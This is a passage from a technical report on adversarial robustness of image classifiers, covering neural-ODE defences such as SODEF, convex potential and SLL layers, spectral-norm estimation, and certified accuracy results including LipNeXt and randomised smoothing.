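The results for the separate attacks are a reason for caution about SODEF's robustness. In the ℓ∞ test, Square reduced SODEF's accuracy to 62.21%, while the three gradient-based attacks left it between 64.15% and 82.92%. Against the TRADES classifier alone, Square was the weakest of the four. Kang and colleagues also found that PGD examples made on an ordinary residual network lowered the accuracy of another SODEF model from 55.59% to 34%. They acknowledged that gradient masking might be the cause.

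Their tests with different final times suggest the same. On CIFAR-100, with a feature extractor trained without adversarial examples, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.87% at T = 5 to 79.10% at T = 10, while accuracy under Square alone stayed at about 87%. Possibly, longer integration contracts the features more strongly and leaves gradients too small for AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks to use. Such contraction need not make the label harder to change, as in the earlier example of dy/dt = −y with a classifier that depends only on the sign of y.

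### SODEF after re-evaluation

Croce and colleagues retested SODEF with the TRADES classifier and found a flaw in the transfer test that Kang and colleagues had run with AutoAttack. AutoAttack returns the original image when it cannot fool a network. It had failed on more than half the images for the TRADES classifier, so most of the images passed on to SODEF were clean. AutoAttack also stops once the label is wrong, without making the error more confident, so its examples are less likely to work on another network.

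Croce and colleagues instead used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically, to push every image as far towards an error as possible on the TRADES classifier. They ran it for 100 iterations with each of three types of loss and counted SODEF as fooled on an image if it misclassified any of the resulting versions. The attack needed no gradient through the ODE. The table gives results for 1,000 images.

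| Size limit | Classifier alone, AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The reported gain disappears in both norms. With 1,000 images, a difference of 1.7 points is 17 images, so the ℓ∞ result alone is weak evidence that SODEF made the classifier worse. But the 52.2% is an upper bound, and an attack designed around the ODE layer might lower it further. SODEF also doubled the time to classify an image. It was one of nine defences in the study that do extra computation for each test image, and Croce and colleagues found that the original papers had overestimated the robustness of all nine. They did not retest the 79.10% result on CIFAR-100.

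RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, shows a similar result for a stronger base network. As of April 2026, it lists SODEF in 16th place for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. SODEF's accuracy is 93.73% on clean images and 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% once the evaluation includes APGD examples transferred from the base network. The base network alone ranks 11th, with a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%. Adding SODEF therefore raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.4. SODEF is the only entry whose listed architecture includes a neural ODE.

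### Implicit layers and small steps

Li, He and Lin proposed residual networks with implicit Euler skip connections in 2020 but, according to Huang and colleagues, tested them only with adversarial training, which by itself makes a network more robust. Crediting any measured robustness to the implicit scheme would therefore require a comparison network trained the same way. The design is not among the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested, nor is it in the RobustBench ranking.

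*IM-BERT* (2025) applies the same idea to BERT, a language model. Its stability argument uses the equation dy/dt = λy, for which implicit Euler is stable at every step size h if λ has a negative real part. The layers of a trained network need not satisfy this condition. When hλ = 0.5, for example, the exact solution grows by a factor of 1.65 per step, forward Euler by 1.5 and implicit Euler by 2. An implicit layer can therefore amplify a perturbation more than an ordinary residual layer.

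Other researchers kept forward Euler but reduced the step. *Towards Robust ResNet* (2019) proposes multiplying the change in every residual block by a small step size h, so that the features change more gradually from block to block.

A small step size h also limits what the network can do. *Dynamical System Inspired Adaptive Time Stepping Controller for Residual Network Families* (2019) notes that smaller steps reduce sensitivity to perturbations but also shorten the total time T when the number of layers is fixed. The features may then not move far enough to separate the classes. If a block ends with a linear operation, training can compensate by enlarging that operation's weights, but this also cancels the small step's effect on the perturbation.

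*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) later reported "no obvious robustness" to adversarial examples in residual networks with steps between 0.1 and 0.001. With steps of 10⁻⁸ or less, the networks were difficult to train and had low accuracy even on clean images. Using a small step was therefore not a substitute for bounding the weights.

### Contractivity-promoting regularisation

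In 2025, Zakwan and colleagues tried to obtain contraction by penalising certain weights during training. Their equation is dy/dt = σ(Ky + b), with a smooth activation whose slope lies between 0.1 and 1. They prove that it is contractive if every diagonal entry of K is negative and, for this activation,

0.2|Kᵢᵢ| > ρ + Σ(|Kᵢⱼ| + |Kⱼᵢ|),

where the sum runs over all j other than i. The number ρ sets the rate of contraction. In a convolution, the diagonal entries are the centre weights of the filters that connect each channel to itself, so training can penalise the filters directly without building the large matrix K.

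Zakwan and colleagues chose ρ = 2, which requires every centre weight to be below −10. Training only penalises violations, so a finished network may not meet this condition. Even if it does, by this report's calculation, the inequality makes the squared distance shrink at rate ρ, so the distance shrinks at rate ρ/2, half the rate in the paper. The network stops at T = 0.1, after ten forward Euler steps of 0.01, and by then the equation is guaranteed to shrink a perturbation by only about 10%. Actual contraction may be stronger where the activation slopes are larger than 0.1.

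Zakwan and colleagues trained ten versions of each network on unperturbed images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then tested the networks on images perturbed with random noise, salt-and-pepper noise (which corrupts a share of the pixels), FGSM and PGD. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Test | MNIST, plain | MNIST, regularised | FashionMNIST, plain | FashionMNIST, regularised |
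|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 98% | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 45% | 79% | 47% | 72% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 30% of pixels | 42% | 48% | 38% | 42% |
| FGSM, up to 0.03 per pixel | 42% | 68% | 13% | 28% |
| PGD, up to 0.03 per pixel | 36% | 66% | 11% | 26% |

The regularised networks do better in every test with perturbed images and lose no accuracy on clean ones. Their solver has a fixed step, so it cannot mask gradients the way DOPRI5 did. In a transfer test on MNIST, the regularised network was 89.3% accurate on PGD examples made on the plain network and 64.9% accurate on examples made on the regularised network itself. Zakwan and colleagues take this as evidence against gradient masking.

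That evidence is limited. An attack that uses a network's own gradients can succeed more often than a transfer attack even if some masking is present, because examples made on a weaker network often transfer poorly. Zakwan and colleagues used the standard FGSM and PGD attacks without adapting them to the defence. They also reported no results for AutoAttack, a CW attack or a gradient-free attack such as SPSA or Square. Tests of these kinds had exposed weaknesses in SONet and raised doubts about SODEF.

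The perturbations were also small, changing each pixel by at most 0.03, while Yan and colleagues and Kang and colleagues used changes of up to 0.3 or more on MNIST. Yan and colleagues' plain neural ODE, also trained only on clean images, kept 83.5% accuracy under FGSM with changes of up to 0.15, while the plain network in the 2025 experiments fell to 42% at 0.03. The two networks differ in size and training, but the contrast suggests that the regulariser improved an unusually fragile baseline. The regulariser has not been tested on a stronger network.

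## When does a stability argument certify robustness?

A stability argument certifies robustness when it bounds the effect of every operation between the pixels and the scores, and the bound is small compared with the margin. The networks in the previous section were not certified because their theorems either gave no usable numerical bound or covered only the middle layers. Meunier and colleagues used the symmetric layer, with a time step computed from its weights, to build a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 from end to end.

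### The convex potential layer

Their convex potential layer is

y − (2/‖K‖²)Kᵀσ(Ky + b).

This is one forward Euler step of the symmetric layer, with the largest step size for which the layer is provably non-expansive when the activation's slope is at most 1. Training needs no constraint on K because the step size adjusts to it. With ReLU, for example, doubling both K and b leaves the layer unchanged.

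With one hidden unit and ReLU, the layer folds space along the plane k·y + b = 0, where k is the unit's weight vector. It leaves points with k·y + b ≤ 0 where they are and reflects all others across the plane, as K = [1, −1] did when it sent (1, 0) to (0, 1). The distance between two points stays the same if they are on the same side of the plane and shrinks if they are on opposite sides.

As in that example, the reflection approximates the differential equation's solution poorly, so the certificate depends on the proof for the discrete layer. The full step preserves differences in the direction of k, whereas half the step would put the point on the plane and erase them. Meunier and colleagues also tried implicit Euler, which needs no step limit, but their first experiments were not competitive and training took too long.

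### A certificate for one image

The rest of the network must not stretch perturbations either. Ruthotto and Haber add channels with learned convolutions, which can have any norm. Meunier and colleagues add channels filled with zeros, which preserves distances. They reduce the number of features by discarding some, which cannot increase distances. Averaging neighbouring pixels or taking their maximum is also safe. In the simplest version, ten of the last layer's features serve as the ten class scores.

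Since the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the margin condition gives a certified radius of the margin divided by √2. Suppose the two highest scores for an image are 2.1 and 1.6. The margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.354. This covers two of the perturbation sizes that researchers usually test, 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282), but not the third, 108/255 (0.424). The three sizes require margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. Rescaling the pixels also changes this bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the network first divides every pixel value by 0.25, the bound rises to 4 and the radius for the same margin falls to 0.088.

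These margins look small beside those of ordinary classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary residual network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

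A certificate guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct. A wrong label is just as stable if the network assigns it by a wide margin. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correctly labelled images that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

### Estimating the spectral norm

The layer requires ‖K‖, which Meunier and colleagues estimate by power iteration. Each layer stores a vector u. One round multiplies u by K and rescales the result to length 1 to get v, then multiplies v by Kᵀ and rescales again to get the new u. Every round turns u further towards the direction that K stretches most. The estimate of ‖K‖ is (Ku)·v. Because the weights change slowly in training, one round per update is enough to keep the estimate close. For certification, Meunier and colleagues run 100 rounds in each layer.

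They describe computing the spectral norm as NP-hard, but that is true of certain other operator norms. A singular value decomposition gives the spectral norm in polynomial time, and the practical obstacle is the size of the matrix. A convolution with 70 channels on a 32 × 32 image corresponds to a 71,680 × 71,680 matrix. If the filter wraps around at the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits this matrix into 1,024 blocks of 70 × 70, whose singular values are easy to compute.

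Power iteration approaches ‖K‖ from below, and an estimate that is too low makes the step too large. For example, let K stretch the first feature by 1 and the second by 0.9, and start from u = (1, 1)/√2. After one round the estimate is 0.957 instead of 1, so the step is 2.19 instead of 2. When the first hidden unit is active, the layer multiplies a gap in the first feature by 1 − 2.19 = −1.19. If the estimate is low by a small percentage, the layer can stretch a gap by about four times that percentage. By this report's calculation, a 1% underestimate in each of the 27 layers of the smallest published network would allow a total stretch of 2.9, and every certified radius would have to shrink to about a third.

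Power iteration can underestimate the spectral norm of K even after 100 rounds. Suppose K stretches one direction by 1 and 9,999 others by 0.99, and the starting vector contains all of them equally. After 100 rounds the estimate is still 0.990. Starting from the vector stored during training would probably give a much better estimate, but the procedure doesn't prove how close that estimate is. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) makes the same objection and notes that a certificate needs a guaranteed upper bound.

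Gram iteration, which *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) applies to convolutions, provides such a bound. It starts with G = K and repeatedly replaces G by GᵀG, using the conjugate transpose if G is complex. After N rounds, it takes the square root of the sum of G's squared entries and raises the result to the power 1/2^N. That square root is never smaller than the spectral norm of G, so the final value is an upper bound on the spectral norm of K after any number of rounds. In the example with two features, the first four rounds give 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001, and in the example with 10,000 directions, nine rounds give 1.0003. A slight overestimate only makes the step slightly smaller. Each round takes more computation than a round of power iteration because it multiplies whole matrices.

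### The first certified accuracies

Meunier and colleagues tested four sizes of network and compared them with networks built from orthogonal convolutions, which preserve all distances. The table gives results for their smallest and largest networks and for SOC+, an orthogonal network trained with additional techniques. All certificates are for ℓ2 perturbations.

| Network | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
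|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smallest | 75.6% | 62.3% | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-10, largest | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SOC+ | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100, smallest | 44.0% | 29.9% | 19.1% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, largest | 47.8% | 33.4% | 20.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100, SOC+ | 47.8% | 34.8% | 23.7% | 15.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest network took over seven times as long per training epoch as the smallest, but its certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255 was only 2.1 points higher. Networks with up to 1,000 convex potential layers trained without normalisation, but the very deep ones were no more accurate.

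In another experiment, Meunier and colleagues replaced the computed step with h = 1, which removed the guarantee and raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 85.1%. Under PGD with perturbations of up to 36/255, this network's accuracy was 61.5%. The smallest certified network is guaranteed at least 62.3% under any attack of that size. The two networks may differ in size, but the one without a guarantee was no more robust, because 61.5% is an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst such attack.

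The certificates may also understate the robustness of convex potential layers, because their true Lipschitz constant can be well below 1, while an orthogonal layer's is exactly 1. Under PGD with perturbations of up to 0.8, the smallest convex potential network was over ten points more accurate than a ten-layer orthogonal one. The attack used only ten steps, so this difference is weaker evidence than the certified accuracies.

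### A separate step for each hidden unit

The convex potential layer uses one step for all hidden units, so units with small weights have little effect. Suppose K multiplies the first feature by 1 and the second by 0.1, with ReLU and no bias. The step is 2, and the layer multiplies a positive second feature by 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.98. In 2023, Araujo, Havens and colleagues introduced the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), named after semidefinite programming, which gives each unit its own step:

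y − 2KᵀT⁻¹σ(Ky + b).

Here T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries tᵢ, and T − KKᵀ must have no negative eigenvalue. The convex potential layer is the case where every tᵢ equals ‖K‖². In the example, t₂ can be 0.01, which lets the layer reflect the second feature at full strength.

The proof needs only a small change to the earlier one for the time step. With z and w defined as they were there, the squared gap after the layer is

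‖z‖² − 4(Kz)·T⁻¹w + 4‖KᵀT⁻¹w‖².

For an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, the middle term removes at least 4Σwᵢ²/tᵢ. Under the condition on T, the last term adds at most this amount, so the gap cannot grow. The layer's second matrix is −Kᵀ with each column scaled by a positive factor. This is the most general form that the logarithmic norm allowed for a layer with two weight matrices, except that it also allowed factors of zero.

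SLL needs no power iteration. It computes

tᵢ = Σⱼ |(KKᵀ)ᵢⱼ| qⱼ/qᵢ,

where training chooses the positive numbers qᵢ. These sums always satisfy the condition on T, although they can be larger than necessary when the weight vectors of several hidden units overlap.

In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to residual layers with several hidden layers. The layer computes Ay + Bw, where A multiplies the old features and w is the output of the inner network. A matrix inequality built from all the weights guarantees the Lipschitz constant. To satisfy it, they factor the matrix into the form LDLᵀ, with L triangular and D block-diagonal, and choose the weights so that every block of D is positive definite. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c) is positive definite exactly when a > 0 and c − b²/a > 0. The factorisation produces a remainder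 like c − b²/a for each block.

By this report's calculation, a deeper inner network restricts how the layer can carry old features forward. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1 and a target constant of 1, the first block of D is I − AᵀA. If A is the identity, as in an ordinary residual layer, this block is zero, and the inequality forces the weights entering and leaving the inner network to be zero. A layer that uses its inner network therefore cannot pass the old features through unchanged, so it is no longer an Euler step in the usual sense. Juston and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 small tabular datasets. They also outline a version for convolutions, but the tabular results do not show how it would perform on images.

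### The best results from 2025 and 2026

The highest certified accuracies in recent comparisons come from networks of orthogonal matrices. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, which had the best results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for perturbations of ℓ2 size 36/255 when it appeared. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson then trained networks with up to two billion weights and reported higher values in *LipNeXt* (2026). The table gives certified accuracies for ℓ2 perturbations, with LipNeXt's accuracy on clean images for comparison. "Generated" means training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model.

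| Test set and radius | Extra data | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, certified | LipNeXt, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | none | 70.6% | 73.2% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | generated | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | none | 40.2% | 44.1% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | generated | 49.1% | 55.2% | 63.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | none | 29.0% | 35.0% | 45.5% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | none | 37.6% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
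| ImageNet, 1 | none | not given | 22.4% | 41.0% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, BRONet reached 40.7% with generated data. LipNeXt scored only half a point higher with more than twenty times as many weights, but it used no extra data. At a radius of 1, the previous best network in the comparison certified 14.2%.

Older layers still have the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius on CIFAR-10 when training uses no extra data. At 108/255, SLL certifies 47.1% and AOL, another near-orthogonal design, certifies 49.0%, while the two LipNeXt networks certify 45.9% and 43.3%. SLL and AOL achieve this with lower clean accuracy, at 73.3% and 71.6%. On CIFAR-100, SLL and the larger LipNeXt tie at 22.2%.

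*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also claims state-of-the-art certified accuracy, for a network that combines 1-Lipschitz layers with internal randomness. The network's proven Lipschitz constant is 2, so it needs twice the margin of a 1-Lipschitz network to certify the same radius.

### How much remains of the differential equation

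LipNeXt keeps every weight matrix orthogonal and uses no residual update. Each block mixes the channels with these matrices, shifts some channels by one pixel and replaces some features with their absolute values. LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions because, as Hu and colleagues prove, a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign.

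The layers are related to the differential equation, although neither this derivation nor BRONet's uses it. Meunier and colleagues show that two older kinds of orthogonal layer solve dy/dt = Ay for an antisymmetric A, one exactly and the other by the implicit midpoint scheme. BRONet's matrices are reflections of the form I − 2P, where P projects onto a subspace. A convex potential layer gives the same matrix if the rows of K are perpendicular unit vectors and σ is the identity. LipNeXt's activation is a convex potential layer with fixed weights, since such a layer can compute |y|.

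Of the methods in these comparisons, only the convex potential layer comes directly from the stability argument. SLL has the same form but was derived algebraically. How a layer was derived seems to matter less than the data and the rest of the network. When researchers put seven kinds of Lipschitz-bounded layer, including SLL and BRONet's, into comparable networks and trained them with generated images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

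### Rounding errors and faulty certifiers

The proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. LipNeXt trains in a number format with two to three significant digits and approximates its updates of the orthogonal matrices. By this report's calculation, the roughest approximation makes a matrix stretch some vectors by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per update. Hu and colleagues restore orthogonality after every pass through the training data, so the drift stays small. But as Brau and colleagues point out, whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole procedure.

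Software faults can do more damage. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a method for training Lipschitz-bounded classifiers. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images as robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. They responded by writing a certifier and proving its code correct.

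Contraction proofs can help to find faults in neural network verifiers. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label a network assigns to an image. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs networks that are robust by design and checks whether verifiers recognise them. One construction stacks convolutional blocks that each shrink ℓ∞ distances by a fixed factor, then gives the correct class a margin larger than any change that can remain. The tests revealed numerical tolerance problems and a programming error in popular verifiers.

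### Comparison with other defences

The main alternatives differ in what they can guarantee for a single image.

| Defence | Guarantee | Work for each test image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | one pass through the network |
| Formal verification | certain, if the verifier finds a proof | an optimisation problem, often very slow |
| Randomised smoothing | holds with a chosen probability | many passes with random noise |
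| Lipschitz-bounded network | certain, apart from rounding and software errors | one pass |

Adversarial training attacks the network during training and trains it to classify the perturbed images correctly. Because the attacks do not always find the worst perturbation, low training loss does not prove robustness. The approach still gives the best measured results. Brau and colleagues cite a network, trained with 300 million generated images, that has 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. LipNeXt's 81.7% is for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255, so the higher figure does not mean that LipNeXt is more robust.

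Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and chooses the class that receives the most votes. If the noise has standard deviation s, and the two most likely classes have probabilities p and p′ under this noise, the certified ℓ2 radius is

(s/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(p′)),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With s = 0.5, p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This is also a Lipschitz argument. Brau and colleagues explain that Ψ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s, whatever network casts the votes. The noise supplies the bound, so the method works with any classifier.

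The true probabilities are unknown and must be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical and large radii require many votes. If s = 0.5, every vote agrees and the required confidence is 99.9%, then by this report's calculation 100 votes certify a radius of 0.75 and 10,000 votes certify 1.60. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast by replacing much of the sampling with a local linear approximation of the network. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks currently give the best certified results for ℓ2 perturbations.

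### Non-expansive networks for classification and image reconstruction

Celledoni et al. and Sherry et al. stayed closer to numerical analysis than the designers of the leading classifiers. Celledoni et al. built networks that balance expanding layers with contracting ones, and tested them under adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Sherry et al. also tested classification under attack, and used their networks to remove noise and blur from images.

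Image reconstruction doesn't involve class labels, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 is useful without a margin. It guarantees that two noisy images are no further apart after the network denoises them. But if a blur halves the distance between two images, such a network cannot recover both exactly, because that would require doubling the distance.

Sherry and colleagues therefore used their network as a denoiser within an iterative method. Such a method alternates between two operations. One moves the current image x towards agreement with the blurred photograph, and the other removes noise. If B is the blur and p the photograph, the first operation can be

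x − τBᵀ(Bx − p),

which is a symmetric layer with the identity as its activation, and it is non-expansive for τ ≤ 2/‖B‖². As with the denoiser alone, steps slightly below the limit make the iterations converge if a fixed point exists. The final image can still depend on the photograph with a Lipschitz constant above 1, because p enters again at every iteration. This is how the method can undo a blur even though its denoiser is non-expansive.

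### What the constraint costs

Certified classifiers are usually less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, but a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself cause errors, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier that assigns the same labels. Béthune and colleagues argued in *The Many Faces of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) that such networks can fit arbitrarily complicated class boundaries. In later work, they identified the settings of the training loss as crucial for the balance between accuracy and robustness.

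The training loss can cause an error even when the Lipschitz constraint permits a correct answer. In an example constructed for this report, ten training inputs of class A lie at 0 and one input of class B lies at 0.1. A 1-Lipschitz score f should be positive for A and negative for B, and values such as 0.05 and −0.05 satisfy this. But the cross-entropy loss is smallest when f is about 2.3 at 0 and 2.2 at 0.1, so the network mislabels the class B input. Raising both scores to these values reduces the total loss on the ten class A inputs by more than it increases the loss on the one class B input.

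Dividing f by a small number, called the temperature, before computing the loss changes the result. At a temperature of 0.01, the best values are about 0.06 and −0.04, and all eleven labels are correct. But the certified radii are only 0.06 and 0.04, whereas the first solution certified class A up to 2.3. Some conflict between accuracy and certified radius is unavoidable, because no classifier can protect two inputs of different classes at a radius of more than half the distance between them.

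Published experiments show the same pattern. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Meunier and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the margin in their loss. Hu and colleagues trained two networks on ImageNet. The one trained for a radius of 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and the one trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0%.

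Besides the loss, model size and training data matter. Without extra data, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, and adding generated images largely solved the problem. Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy.

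An approximation theorem by Murari and colleagues suggests that the architecture need not limit the certified radius. The theorem covers residual networks with one output, which is enough for two classes. The ideal output is the signed distance to the class boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, because its certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

According to Brau and colleagues, the corresponding question for networks with several outputs is open. An argument worked out for this report avoids that question by using a separate network for each class, whose score approximates the signed distance to the edge of that class's region. At a distance d inside the correct class's region, that class scores d and every other class scores at most −d, so the margin is at least 2d. The difference between two such scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so the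 certified radius is at least d, the best possible value. The open question therefore matters when classes share layers, as they do in practice. The theorem also does not establish how large the networks must be or whether training finds them.

The limit that Meunier and colleagues state for products of linear steps down convex potentials does not hold. Every matrix with norm at most 1 is the product of an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and another orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal matrices are products of reflections, and reflections and the diagonal matrix are all permitted steps. For example, changing (y₁, y₂) to (y₁, −y₂) and then swapping the two features rotates the plane by 90 degrees. Two of the largest permitted Euler steps can therefore produce a rotation, although the parabolic equation cannot.
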